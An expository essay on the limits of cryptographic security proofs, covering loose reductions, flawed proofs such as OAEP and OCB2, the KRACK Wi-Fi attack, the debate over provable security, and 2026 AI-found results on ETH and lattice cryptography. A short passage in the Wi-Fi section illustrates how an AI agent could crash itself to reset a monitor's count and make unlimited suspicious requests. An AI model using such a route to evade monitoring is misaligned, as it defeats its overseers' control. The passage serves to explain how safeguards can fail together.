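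A guarantee about an AI system would also have to cover large numbers of uses. A proved limit on the chance of harm in a single conversation would offer less protection against people who want the harmful outcome, because they can keep starting new conversations until they get it. (Error rates in theorems about debate, where AI systems argue before a judge, raise the same issue.)

### Theorems that give no numbers

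An asymptotic theorem may not state the gap. It typically shows that if no polynomial-time attacker can solve the hard problem, none can break the scheme. Polynomial time means the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the key size, but that power could be 2 or 20. Such a theorem can hold for a scheme that is insecure at every key size people would use in practice.

The Blum-Blum-Shub generator shows how this can mislead people. It produces random-looking bits by repeatedly squaring a secret number modulo n and outputting the last few bits of each result. Taking more bits per squaring makes it faster. Theorists proved that taking O(log log n) bits each time is safe if factoring is hard, but the O hides a constant factor and the result holds only for large enough n. Some people still concluded that they could safely take 9 bits for a 768-bit n, because log₂ log₂ n is about 9.6.

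Koblitz and Menezes checked this against the best concrete bounds available. One bound guaranteed security only against attackers whose running time was less than a huge negative number, and the other only against those whose running time was less than 2 to a large negative power, a tiny fraction of a single step. Neither bound rules out any attack. A bound can go negative because the formula subtracts the reduction's own running time from the time needed to solve the hard problem. The calculation removes the proof as a reason for trusting the 9-bit version, though it isn't an attack on the generator.

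Two bounds with the same asymptotic form can give very different guarantees in practice. *Multiforked IEM and a Note on IEM Tightness* (2025) compares two bounds for an idealized model of ciphers such as AES. With 128-bit blocks, ten rounds and 2¹¹⁰ queries, one bound limits an attacker's advantage to 2⁻⁵⁰, while the other gives no guarantee.

The signature scheme MQDSS had this problem. Its designers proved an asymptotic theorem based on the difficulty of solving systems of quadratic equations. They acknowledged that the theorem didn't establish the security of any particular size, and chose sizes by studying the fastest known ways to solve the equations. They then submitted a version to the US standards agency NIST that was meant to have 128-bit security, meaning an attack should take about 2¹²⁸ operations. In August 2019 Kales and Zaverucha showed how to forge a signature in about 2⁹⁵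 operations. That is more than eight billion times fewer than the designers intended, but the attack still takes exponential time, so it doesn't contradict the theorem.

Concrete security makes such losses visible, and proof-checking software can help track them. *Game Hopping in Lean* (2026) presents a machine-checked theorem that bounds the attacker's advantage by a sum with one term for each use of an assumption. Each term depends on a particular reduction, and more complex reductions give a weaker guarantee.

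### Larger keys, ignored gaps and better proofs

The most cautious response to a loose proof is to enlarge the key until the bound is good enough. The argument for this is strong, because the theorem then covers the scheme at the size people use, whether or not attackers can exploit the gap. But larger keys can make the scheme much slower. Bellare and Rogaway calculated that full-domain hash needed a 3,447-bit modulus to get the guarantee that a tight proof would give at 1,024 bits. Since the time for an RSA computation grows roughly with the cube of the modulus length, signing would take almost 40 times as long.

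Coron's proof reduced the extra key length needed but did not eliminate it. For 80-bit security and 2³⁰ signatures, Kakvi and Kiltz put the required modulus at about 2,432 bits, compared with 1,248 for a tight proof. Some gaps are too large to fix realistically with bigger keys, such as the gap of 2⁵⁰⁴ that Koblitz and Menezes report for one reduction in lattice-based cryptography.

Standards bodies generally ignore tightness gaps when they recommend key sizes. Menezes calculated that, under the original full-domain hash proof, 80-bit security would require a modulus of at least 4,000 bits, and remarked that "no one would take such a recommendation seriously." He also noted that Xavier Boyen compared three encryption schemes in 2008 and favoured the one with the tightest reduction, although all three reductions were very loose. The internet standard that Boyen co-wrote for two of the schemes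 didn't recommend larger keys to make up for the gaps.

Standards bodies can also be inconsistent about tightness. Daniel Bernstein found an error in a tight proof relating the single-user security of Schnorr signatures to their multi-user security, and the Internet Engineering Task Force then debated whether to include the public key in the hash. Including the key restored a tight proof, so the task force required it, even though the known proofs of single-user security were already very loose, apart from one that relied on especially strong idealizations.

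The best argument for ignoring a tightness gap is that it may reflect only the limits of a proof technique. Koblitz and Menezes, who usually criticize people for neglecting gaps, give an example from elliptic-curve cryptography. When all users share one curve, a tight proof shows that finding some user's key is about as hard as finding the key of a user chosen in advance, but no tight proof is known when each user has a different curve. It would be strange to conclude from this that sharing a curve makes private keys safer.

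This argument justifies ignoring a gap only when there is a specific reason to think the gap is harmless, such as the one the extra random bit provides for full-domain hash. The attack on MACs makes the argument a poor default. Chatterjee, Koblitz and colleagues complained in *Another Look at Tightness II* (2016) that leading researchers often fail to take large gaps seriously, even in protocols of practical importance.

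Designers can also look for a tighter proof, sometimes by changing the scheme. PSS, Bellare and Rogaway's alternative to full-domain hash, adds a random seed to each message before hashing. The reduction can use fresh seeds for the signatures it has to provide, so it can put the challenge into the attacker's own hash queries. Forging a signature is then almost as unlikely as inverting RSA, and signing takes about as long as before. PSS later became part of the main RSA standard.

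For TLS 1.3, the improvement came from a new proof. According to *Tighter Proofs for the SIGMA and TLS 1.3 Key Exchange Protocols*, the security bounds from earlier reductions weakened as the number of users and sessions grew, until they guaranteed nothing at practical sizes. The new bounds meet the protocol's security targets on standard elliptic curves and improve on the old ones by more than 80 bits in some cases. They depend on a stronger version of a standard hardness assumption, which the paper supports with a proof in an idealized model of the underlying mathematics.

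A recent case involves BBS signatures (unrelated to the Blum-Blum-Shub generator), which let people prove facts about themselves without revealing their identity. A less efficient variant, BBS+, already had a tight proof. In 2023 Tessaro and Zhu published a loose proof for the faster BBS, which then replaced BBS+ in industry and in a draft standard.

The loose proof limits an attacker's chance of success to roughly q²t²/p, where q is the number of signatures, t is the attacker's running time and p is the size of the mathematical group. With q = 2⁶⁴ and p = 2²⁵⁶, this bound reaches 1 when t = 2⁶⁴, so the proof guarantees only 64-bit security. A tight proof would replace q² with q and guarantee 96-bit security.

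*Tight Security for BBS Signatures* (Chairattana-Apirom, Hofheinz and Tessaro, 2026) gives a tight proof for signers who sign each message at most once. The proof also covers the draft standard, in which signing the same message twice produces the same signature. The reduction in the 2023 proof had to guess which one of the q signatures a forger would borrow a component from. The new reduction can use at least 37% of them, so it loses only a small constant factor. Its guarantee essentially matches the best known attack, so the people who switched to BBS when it had only a loose proof were right about the version they were standardizing.

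But Chairattana-Apirom and colleagues also proved that if a signer issues several different signatures on the same message, any reduction of the usual kind to this hard problem must lose a factor of about q. This result doesn't provide an attack, but it means that confidence in more than 64 bits of security for that use has to come from a different kind of proof or from failed attempts to break the scheme.

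## Flawed proofs, missed attacks and the quarrel over "provable security"

Some security proofs contain a mistake or rest on a model that leaves out an attack, which are worse problems than a loose bound. OAEP encryption, the OCB2 encryption standard and the Wi-Fi handshake all had published security proofs, and researchers showed what was wrong 7 to 14 years later. Cryptographers have drawn very different lessons from such cases.

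### OAEP: a missing step

In 1994 Bellare and Rogaway published OAEP, which scrambles a message with fresh randomness before applying RSA or some other operation f that only the key's owner can undo. To encrypt a message x, the sender does the following:

1. It adds a run of zeros to x and picks a random string r.
2. It computes s = (x followed by the zeros) ⊕ G(r), where G is a hash function. The symbol ⊕ (XOR) combines two strings bit by bit, so that combining with the same string twice cancels out.
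3. It computes t = r ⊕ H(s), where H is another hash function.
4. It sends f(s, t).

The recipient undoes f, works back to r and then to x, and rejects anything in which the zeros are missing.

Bellare and Rogaway proved, in the random oracle model, that an attacker is very unlikely to produce a valid ciphertext without hashing the r and s inside it, and therefore without already knowing the message. The attacker would then learn nothing from asking for decryptions. People took this as a proof of security against an attacker who can request the decryption of any ciphertext, including altered versions of the target, except the target itself.

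In *OAEP Reconsidered* (2001), Shoup pointed out that nobody had proved this. The sender of the target ciphertext has also hashed an r, and an attacker may be able to reuse that r without knowing its value. For some choices of f, the attacker could alter s and t inside the ciphertext so that r stays the same and chosen bits of the message flip. The recipient would find the zeros intact and return the altered message, and the attacker would flip the bits back to recover the original. Shoup also showed that no proof of the usual kind, which treats f as a black box, could fill the gap.

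By then OAEP with RSA was the industry standard. In the same year, Fujisaki, Okamoto and colleagues used a special property of RSA to prove the combination secure after all, in *RSA–OAEP is Secure under the RSA Assumption*. A successful attacker still has to hash the sender's s, which reveals a large part of the number encrypted with RSA. Running the attacker again on a disguised copy of the problem reveals part of a related number, and solving a simple equation then gives the rest. Shoup remarked that RSA-OAEP had turned out secure "essentially by accident, rather than by design."

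The repair made the bound looser. Because the attacker has to succeed twice, an advantage of ε gives only about an ε²/4 chance of solving the RSA problem, so an advantage of one in a million becomes a chance of one in four trillion. The reduction also has to work through pairs of hash queries. If the attacker makes 2⁶⁰ queries to each hash function, this takes more than 2¹²⁰ steps, far more than factoring a 1,024-bit modulus, so the theorem guarantees nothing at that size. Shoup's variant, OAEP+, had a complete proof and a better bound, but he conceded that the general version of that proof gave no meaningful guarantee for 1,024-bit RSA either.

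### OCB2: a condition that nobody checked

Rogaway published OCB2, a fast method of authenticated encryption, with a security proof in 2004, and the international standards body ISO adopted it in 2009. In 2018 Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu re-examined the proof, partly to educate themselves, and noticed a small flaw. They believed the scheme was secure and tried several times to fix the proof, but found an attack instead. *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (Inoue and Minematsu, 2018) reports that the attack worked when tested on the reference code.

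OCB2 encrypts most blocks of a message by XORing in a secret mask, applying a block cipher such as AES, and XORing in the mask again. For the last block, it instead applies the mask and the cipher to the block's length, leaves out the second masking, and XORs the result into the block. Rogaway had proved that combining these two methods is safe as long as nobody applies both at the same position. The proof for OCB2 relied on that result, but an attacker can make the receiver break the condition by shortening a message.

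Let ℓ be the code for the length of a full block. The masks for the first two positions are 2L and 4L, where L is secret and the multiplication is a special kind for strings of bits. The simplest attack goes as follows:

1. The attacker gets the sender to encrypt two blocks, ℓ and any known block M. The ciphertext is C₁ = E(ℓ ⊕ 2L) ⊕ 2L and C₂ = M ⊕ E(ℓ ⊕ 4L).
2. The attacker sends the receiver a single block, C₁ ⊕ ℓ, with M ⊕ C₂ as its authentication tag.
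3. The receiver treats this as a last block, so it XORs in E(ℓ ⊕ 2L) and gets ℓ ⊕ 2L as the message.
4. To check the tag, the receiver XORs this message with the mask 6L, which equals 2L ⊕ 4L, and applies E. The result is E(ℓ ⊕ 4L), which equals M ⊕ C₂, so the receiver accepts the forgery.

Within three weeks, other researchers had extended this to decrypting whole messages. *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (Inoue, Iwata and colleagues, 2019) combined the attacks and offered repaired versions with proofs, and ISO began removing OCB2 from its standard. The attacks don't work on the earlier OCB1 or the later OCB3. Bernstein (2018) called the OCB2 story "terrifying," though he noted that Rogaway had been recommending OCB3 for years.

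### Wi-Fi: a correct proof about part of the system

When a phone joins a Wi-Fi network protected by WPA2, the phone and the router exchange four messages to agree on an encryption key. *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (He, Sundararajan and colleagues, 2005) gave a formal proof for this handshake. Other researchers had proved that the encryption used afterwards is secure if no nonce (a number meant for use only once) repeats. In WPA2, the nonce comes from a counter that starts at zero and goes up with each packet. *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef, 2017) reports that nobody found an attack in over a decade, apart from guessing the password.

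In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published one, known as KRACK, for an attacker who can sit between the phone and the router:

1. The phone receives the third handshake message, installs the key and starts encrypting packets from zero.
2. The attacker blocks the phone's confirmation.
3. The router assumes that its third message got lost and sends it again.
4. The phone installs the same key again, which resets the counter to zero.

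The phone now encrypts new packets with nonces it has already used. WPA2 encrypts a packet by XORing it with a random-looking string computed from the key and the nonce, so two packets with the same nonce get the same string. An attacker who knows what one packet contains can work out the string and read the other.

KRACK doesn't contradict the 2005 theorem that the key stays secret, because the attacker never learns the key. The cryptographer Matthew Green wrote in *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) that the proof seemed correct, but that apparently nobody had looked closely at the handshake and the encryption together. Some software made the attack worse. Android 6 phones erased the key from memory after installing it, as the standard suggested, and then reinstalled the erased key, which was all zeros.

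OAEP and OCB2 had errors in their proofs, while the Wi-Fi handshake had a sound proof about an incomplete model. But OCB2 resembles Wi-Fi more than OAEP in one way. OCB2 and Wi-Fi each had a component that was secure under a stated condition, and another part of the system violated that condition.

Safeguards on an AI agent could interact in the same way. A monitor might provably stop any agent that makes more than ten suspicious requests in a session, and a restart procedure might provably restore the agent's settings after a crash. If restarting also resets the monitor's count, an agent that can crash itself can make unlimited suspicious requests.

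### The case against "provable security"

Neal Koblitz, one of the inventors of elliptic-curve cryptography, and Alfred Menezes began a long series of critical papers in 2004. In the first, published in a journal in 2007, they argued that the theorem-proof style of mathematics often has limited relevance to cryptography and leads to papers that are "confusing and misleading."

Koblitz and Menezes object partly to the word "proof." Outsiders expect a proof to be certain and too technical to read, so the word discourages them from asking questions. Koblitz and Menezes prefer "argument," which suggests something that any educated person may examine and doubt. They do grant that proofs make designers more precise, rule out some kinds of attack and can reveal weak points in a design.

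Another complaint is that the protocol in the proof often differs from the one in use. When two Bluetooth devices pair, they exchange points on an elliptic curve, and each displays a six-digit number for the owner to compare. In 2009 Yehuda Lindell published what he called a rigorous proof of this procedure. His version computed the six digits from both coordinates of each point, but real devices used only the x-coordinates. In 2018 Eli Biham and Lior Neumann changed the y-coordinates to zero in transit. The displayed numbers still matched, and a quarter of the time both devices ended up with zero as their secret key.

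Definitions of security can also leave out what attackers do. In 2001 Hugo Krawczyk analyzed how TLS, the web's security protocol, combined encryption and authentication. He proved the method secure and assured users that current implementations were safe. His model omitted padding, the filler that brings a message up to a whole number of blocks. Two years later, researchers recovered parts of messages by observing whether a server rejected a ciphertext for bad padding or for a bad authentication tag. A 2006 revision of TLS removed most of the timing difference between the two kinds of rejection, and a 2011 proof covered the revised scheme on the assumption that attackers couldn't tell why decryption failed. In 2013 AlFardan and Paterson exploited the small timing difference that remained.

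An author can prove a correct theorem and still overestimate the security it guarantees. In 2006 Bellare proved a result about NMAC, a close relative of the popular authentication code HMAC, and concluded that NMAC with the hash function SHA-1 was secure up to about 2⁶⁰ queries. The reduction used a pair of messages that must exist but that nobody can feasibly find. Koblitz and Menezes pointed out that the hardness assumption then also had to hold against attacks that use information nobody can feasibly find. Accounting for such attacks reduces the guarantee to at most 2³⁰ queries. Bellare replied that the field had always understood concrete security this way.

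Koblitz and Menezes also collected proofs that were wrong. They list ten for important schemes, seven of them from the field's two most prestigious conferences, and dozens more for other protocols. By the dates they give for the ten, the errors took 2 to 11 years to be reported in print, with a median of seven and a half. They blame conference deadlines and the habit of putting proofs in appendices that reviewers don't have to read. In 2018 researchers posted 1,251 papers to the field's main preprint archive, about 24 a week, up from fewer than four a week in 2002. We can't calculate a failure rate from these lists of flawed proofs because Koblitz and Menezes didn't count the proofs that held up.

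In their view, much of the real assurance still comes from older methods. Confidence in elliptic-curve cryptography, for example, rests on three decades of people looking for attacks. They also warn that a proof can lead designers to drop useful precautions. When Krawczyk designed a variant of the key-agreement protocol MQV, he left out a check of the other party's public key because the new proof didn't seem to need it. MQV's designers had included the check to stop a known attack. Krawczyk's proof turned out to be flawed, and the old attack worked on some versions of the new protocol.

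### Goldreich's reply

In *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, Oded Goldreich (2006), one of the critics of the random oracle model, called the claims of Koblitz and Menezes "utterly wrong" and their position reactionary.

Goldreich mainly argues that cryptography needs rigour more than other fields do because it deals with adversaries. Engineers can often rely on intuition about normal conditions. But an attacker acts after the designer has finished and deliberately creates conditions the designer didn't expect, where intuition is little help. Goldreich considers assumptions about an attacker justified only when they concern its computing power.

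Goldreich also thought that Koblitz and Menezes had misunderstood what changed in the 1980s. He considered what people proved a more important novelty than the use of proofs. For example, if encryption is defined as secure when nobody can find the key, a scheme that ignores the key and sends the message unchanged meets the definition. He wrote that people had proved schemes secure under inadequate definitions like this one, and that when attackers broke the schemes, some critics blamed the proofs instead of the definitions.

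Proofs can also establish things that intuition would reject. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Goldreich said that an uninformed person would expect no such proofs to exist for hard problems. The reason to believe they exist is a theorem that derives them from the much simpler assumption that some computations are easy to do but hard to reverse.

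Goldreich objected most strongly that Koblitz and Menezes would accept a scheme as secure because of a proof, then infer that a slightly different scheme was secure too, even when the proof depended on the feature that had changed. He asked how anyone could know the change was harmless if the proof was the only way to understand why the original scheme was secure. He regarded mistakes in proofs as a normal part of science and a reason to apply rigorous methods more carefully.

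### How the two sides fare against the record

Reasoning by resemblance has a mixed record. It seems to have worked for full-domain hash signatures, where Kakvi and Kiltz's tight proof later supported the view that the extra random bit hardly matters. It worked badly for OCB2, where the researchers who found the flaw at first thought it was harmless. Goldreich warned that a counterexample that looks contrived in one setting may be natural in another, and the 2025 attack on GKR partly supports his warning.

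He asserted, without giving figures, that schemes based on intuition had failed far more often than those with clear definitions and rigorous analysis. The history of RSA encryption offers some support. The standard that preceded OAEP, PKCS #1 version 1.5, had no such proof. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher showed how to decrypt a message by sending a server about a million altered ciphertexts and observing only which ones it accepted as correctly formatted. James Manger found an attack on OAEP in 2001, but it needs extra information about why a ciphertext failed, which careful programmers can hide. MQV is a counterexample, because it was safer than its "proved" successor in how it handled the checking of public keys. AES, on which many of these schemes rely, has no reduction to a famous hard problem. People trust it because cryptanalysts have attacked it for more than 25 years without a practical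 break.

Most of the attacks described here exploited something a theorem did not cover. KRACK left the key secret but made nonces repeat, a case the encryption proofs explicitly excluded. Manger used error messages and timing. This suggests that correct proofs block the attacks they cover and that attackers look for others. Koblitz and Menezes themselves repeat a remark by Brian Snow that security proofs help adversaries, who learn from them which attacks not to bother with.

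Rogaway, who worked on both OAEP and OCB2, has argued that definitions changed cryptography more than proofs did. His view is between the two camps, although Goldreich would agree with much of it. A good definition remains useful after a proof fails. Everyone agreed on what counted as a forgery, so nobody had to debate whether OCB2 was broken. The researchers could also prove that their repaired versions met the same definition.

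But definitions can become outdated. The standard definition of a secure signature, from 1984, requires that nobody can forge Alice's signature. It doesn't prevent Bob from creating a new key that makes Alice's existing signature appear to be his too. That hardly mattered for contracts, but in an online lottery Bob could use it to claim Alice's winning ticket. In 2015 a researcher found that a draft protocol of Let's Encrypt, which issues security certificates to websites, had this weakness. It would have let an attacker obtain a valid certificate for any website, but the organization fixed it before launch.

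### What machine-checked proofs catch

Bellare and Rogaway were worried about unreadable proofs too. In a 2006 paper on triple encryption, they wrote that "our field may be approaching a crisis of rigor." Three years later, Gaži and Maurer reported an error in that paper's proof.

One remedy is to write proofs in a form that software can check line by line. Koblitz and Menezes were sceptical. They examined a 14,800-line program that was presented in 2006 as reproducing the proof for full-domain hash, and found that it formalized an intuitive argument and left out the interaction with the attacker. They also doubted that the method could prove Coron's better bound, but by 2009 Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues had checked the proof of that bound by machine too.

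Software of this kind would probably have caught the errors in OAEP and OCB2. A checker requires the author to show that an earlier theorem's conditions hold before using it, and nobody could have shown that for OCB2. It also rejects proofs with missing steps, and OAEP's proof had no step linking the property Bellare and Rogaway had established to the one people wanted.

A checker can't detect omissions in the model. TLS 1.3 had already received unusually thorough analysis, some of it automated, when Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron found a new attack in 2019 on devices that share a key in advance. An attacker reflects a device's messages back to it, causing the device to misidentify the other party. Drucker and Gueron traced the oversight to gaps in both a hand-written and an automated analysis.

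Wi-Fi shows how much depends on the choice of model. The first countermeasures to the KRACK attacks were supported only by informal arguments, and in 2018 Vanhoef and Piessens bypassed both the official fix and a countermeasure they had suggested themselves. Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, then built the first model detailed enough to reproduce the attacks. They used Tamarin, a program that takes rules for what each device does, gives the attacker control of the network, and searches for either an attack or a proof that none exists within the model.

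Tamarin models traditionally assume perfect encryption, which nobody can read without the key. A repeated nonce does no harm in such a model, so Tamarin would have missed KRACK. Cremers and colleagues therefore added rules that let the attacker exploit repeated nonces. They also included retransmitted messages and a power-saving mode that looks irrelevant to security but had helped attackers get around earlier defences. Tamarin then found the known attacks, and with certain later countermeasures in place, it proved that the keys stay secret and that the handshake authenticates the devices. The proof covers the design of WPA2, but not a phone whose software departs from that design by installing a key of all zeros, which is why Green wanted machine-checked proofs to extend to the source code.

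## Hardness assumptions that AI overturned or weakened in 2026

Even a correct proof depends on its hardness assumption. In the autumn of 2026, AI models refuted one famous assumption in complexity theory and weakened another that new encryption standards rely on. Neither result provided a practical way to break a deployed system.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle with n switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and is satisfied if at least one of the three is in its named position. The question is whether some setting of the switches satisfies every rule. Chip design and scheduling problems can be translated into this form.

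Trying every setting of n switches takes up to 2ⁿ attempts, so each extra switch doubles the work. Researchers have found faster methods that take about 1.31ⁿ steps, which is still exponential. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that exponential time is unavoidable. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) states that for some constant c greater than zero, no algorithm solves every 3-SAT puzzle in 2^(cn) steps.

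The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is a stronger claim than P ≠ NP, which would still allow an algorithm that takes 2^√n steps. Because ETH is stronger, researchers could use it to prove that, if it is true, many other problems have no dramatically faster algorithm. For example, deciding whether a network can be coloured with three colours so that no two linked points match would also take exponential time.

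OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced on 26 October 2026 that the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is false. That evening in California, Anthropic published an independent refutation, *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The notation 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ means the exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n. An internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October, with no human input. The algorithm also solves the harder problem of counting the settings that satisfy every rule.

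Both companies had their results checked in Lean, a proof-checking program, which helped because people found the original proofs hard to follow. According to 许 (2026) in the China Science Daily article *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, OpenAI asked Ryan Williams of MIT to lead an outside review, and Williams recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi themselves. The reviewers worked without pay or confidentiality agreements. Impagliazzo described the first version they received as completely unreadable, so the group prepared a clearer one before the announcement.

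Someone still has to check that the statement given to Lean is the intended one. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider compared the Lean statement with the main theorem of the claimed refutation. He found that the Lean version correctly expresses the result, but with a weaker bound that is still enough to refute ETH.

### Exhaustive search on any input that a computer could hold

An algorithm can refute ETH and still be useless in practice. One that takes 2^(1000√n) steps would refute it because the exponent grows more slowly than n, but it would be faster than trying all 2ⁿ settings only when there are more than a million switches.

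Szeider calculated where this point lies for OpenAI's algorithm, a number that OpenAI's paper doesn't give. The version in the main text is plain exhaustive search on any puzzle with fewer than 2 to the power of 10 billion variables (the switches). The version that achieves the bound in the main theorem is in an appendix, and it is exhaustive search on any puzzle with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses (the rules). Both limits are far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so nobody could write down a puzzle large enough to benefit.

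OpenAI's algorithm is therefore slower than older methods for any puzzle that fits in a computer. With 100 switches, exhaustive search takes up to 2¹⁰⁰ steps, while the older methods take about 2³⁹.

These thresholds apply only to OpenAI's algorithm, and a different one could have a much lower threshold. A month after the announcements, Cook (2026) reported in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that a simpler refutation already existed. The 27 years in which nobody refuted ETH now look like weaker evidence for it than they had seemed. People missed a simple argument, perhaps because most of those who worked with ETH were using it to prove other things.

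### A true theorem with a false hypothesis

As Szeider notes, every lower bound that assumes ETH now has a false premise. So do bounds that assume the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), a stronger version about rules with more than three switches.

One of these bounds is about edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. The textbook method takes time proportional to the square of the length, so doubling the length of the texts quadruples the time. In 2015 Arturs Backurs and Piotr Indyk proved that no algorithm can be substantially faster if SETH is true. They showed how to turn a much faster method for edit distance into a SAT algorithm that SETH rules out.

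The theorem is still correct, because "if A, then B" doesn't become false when A does. But it is no longer a reason to believe B, and it isn't a reason to believe B is false either. The proof turns fast edit-distance algorithms into fast SAT algorithms, not the other way round, so the refutation of SETH doesn't provide a faster way to compare texts. Comparing them may still be as hard as people thought, but showing that would take a different argument.

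When the hardness assumption behind a security proof fails, whether attackers can break the scheme depends on whether the new algorithm works on the particular problems the scheme uses, at the sizes it uses. *How to Respond Not if but When* (Knodel, 2026) makes a similar point about the news coverage in November, which often treated a mathematical breakthrough as a break of encryption.

A failed assumption could be good news when an impossibility result about AI depends on it. For example, if the cryptographic assumptions behind the theorem on undetectable backdoors turned out to be false, the theorem would no longer rule out a good test for backdoors, though someone would still have to invent one.

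Hardness conjectures can also be proved. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as Scott Aaronson reported that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. This algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns the permanent of a matrix, whose formula is the determinant's with every minus sign changed to a plus. The determinant is easy to compute, but the conjecture implies that the permanent can't be computed with only polynomially many additions and multiplications. Theorems that assumed VP ≠ VNP now hold without the assumption. The proofs don't show that any encryption scheme is secure, because VP ≠ VNP concerns the worst case of a different problem.

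### Lattices and noisy equations

The other assumption that AI weakened underlies post-quantum cryptography, which is intended to resist quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer could factor the numbers used in RSA, so NIST has standardized replacements. The two main ones are ML-KEM, for setting up encryption keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures. Ryan (2026) reports in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that most web browsers and servers support ML-KEM and that Signal and iMessage use it.

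Both schemes rely on lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points, like the corners of the squares on graph paper but usually in hundreds of dimensions. Every point is a sum of whole-number multiples of a set of arrows called a basis. If the arrows are long and nearly parallel, it is hard to find the shortest step between grid points or the grid point nearest to a given location.

Lattice encryption typically hides such a problem inside a set of equations with small errors, called learning with errors (LWE). For example, suppose the secret is the pair (3, 5) and all arithmetic is modulo 17. The owner publishes two equations about the secret (a, b):

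- 2a + 7b ≈ 8. The exact value is 7, and the owner added 1.
- 4a + b ≈ 16. The exact value is 0, and the owner subtracted 1, which gives 16 modulo 17.

Solving these as exact equations gives (4, 0), which is wrong in both places. School algebra would recover the secret, even with hundreds of unknowns, if there were no errors, but each step of the algebra makes the errors larger until they hide the answer. The exact values correspond to a point in a lattice and the published values to a location nearby, so finding the secret amounts to finding the nearest lattice point.

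In 2005 Oded Regev proved that anyone who can solve randomly chosen learning with errors (LWE) problems could use that ability, together with a quantum computer, to find fairly short vectors in every lattice of the corresponding dimension, including the hardest ones. This result, called a worst-case reduction, made LWE very attractive to cryptographers. RSA has no such reduction, and some large numbers are easy to factor, so people generating RSA keys have to avoid them.

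At practical sizes the reduction guarantees very little. Koblitz and Menezes report a tightness gap of 2⁵⁰⁴ for a reduction of this kind. With that gap, 128-bit security would follow only if the worst-case lattice problem took at least 2⁶³² steps. The highest security level in NIST's standards is meant to match a 256-bit cipher, which an attacker could break in about 2²⁵⁶ steps, so nobody could have derived the key sizes from the theorem. Designers chose them by estimating how much computation the best known attacks would need.

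### The shortcut that made lattices practical

Plain LWE needs large keys because every equation has its own random coefficients. The standards save space by using equations whose coefficients are related. They treat a list of n numbers as the coefficients of a polynomial and work modulo Xⁿ + 1. Multiplying by X then shifts every number one place along, and the last number moves to the front with its sign reversed. One list of 256 numbers therefore determines 256 equations, which would otherwise need 65,536 coefficients.

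The size of each list, n, is the ring degree. Real schemes combine several lists, and the number of lists is the rank, k. Lattices built this way are called module lattices, and the corresponding problem is Module-LWE, or Ring-LWE when there is only one list. At its middle security level, ML-KEM has k = 3 and a public key of 1,184 bytes. FrodoKEM, which lacks the extra structure, has a public key of 15,632 bytes at the same level.

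Module-LWE has a worst-case reduction too, but only from the hardest lattices with the same structure, so the reduction offers no protection if the structure itself is a weakness. Ryan explains that the most practical attacks essentially ignore the structure, and that people had assumed structured lattices were as hard to break as generic ones.

In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) recalls asking "why dance on the ledge?" when NIST settled on structured lattices in 2022 instead of accepting larger keys. He never got a fully convincing answer. The obvious reason is that every secure connection has to send these keys, so larger keys mean more data to send. But to get smaller keys, designers accepted an additional assumption, which AI later weakened.

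### A quasi-polynomial quantum attack

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a collection of AI-discovered results about lattices, including a quantum algorithm for some module-lattice problems. The collection's title leaked before publication. Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency executive who knew it, posted a cryptographic hash of the title, which would let him prove later that he had known. According to Aaronson, Michael DeBono then used AI models to guess plausible titles until one matched the hash. The hash function had no flaw, and guessing would have worked even with a random oracle, because a hash hides only what people can't guess.

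For a fixed rank, the algorithm takes quasi-polynomial time, roughly n^(log n), which grows faster than any polynomial but far slower than an exponential. If n is 65,536, then n^(log₂ n) is 2²⁵⁶, while 2ⁿ is 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶. An assumption that rules out only polynomial-time attacks would survive this result. But people had expected quantum attacks on these problems to take far longer, and Aaronson concluded that the problems can no longer be considered hard for a quantum computer. According to a Reuters report quoted in Tsai's *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (2026), Anthropic said the result had lowered its "long-term confidence" in ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

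The simple formula, which would give an alarmingly low 2⁶⁴ steps at n = 256, leaves out constants and the effect of the rank. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) had been examining the results since Anthropic shared them with several members on 16 November. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimated that breaking even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA in this way would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, under assumptions that favour the attacker. The best previously known attacks need vastly less computation than that, but still far more than anyone can carry out.

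The new attack compares best with the old ones when the ring degree n grows, but the two standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, keep n at 256 and reach higher security levels by raising the rank k. The rank appears in the exponent of the attack's running time, n^(poly(k) · log n), where poly(k) is some polynomial in k. If poly(k) were k², for example, going from rank 2 to rank 4 would multiply the exponent by four. FN-DSA, another signature scheme chosen by NIST, does raise the degree, from 512 to 1,024, but Ryan considers these numbers much too small for the attack.

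When Aaronson first wrote about the result, he knew only that the constants were bad, and warned that people often improve constants. After the paper came out, he added in an update quoted by Tsai that the danger to Ring-LWE and Module-LWE encryption might depend strongly on whether somebody can reduce the effect of the rank. CIRG expects improvements soon, but leaves open whether they will make the standards easier to break. Its assessment also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that use OpenAI's refutation of ETH and run on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time. The security of these schemes did not rest on ETH, but its refutation still helped attackers.

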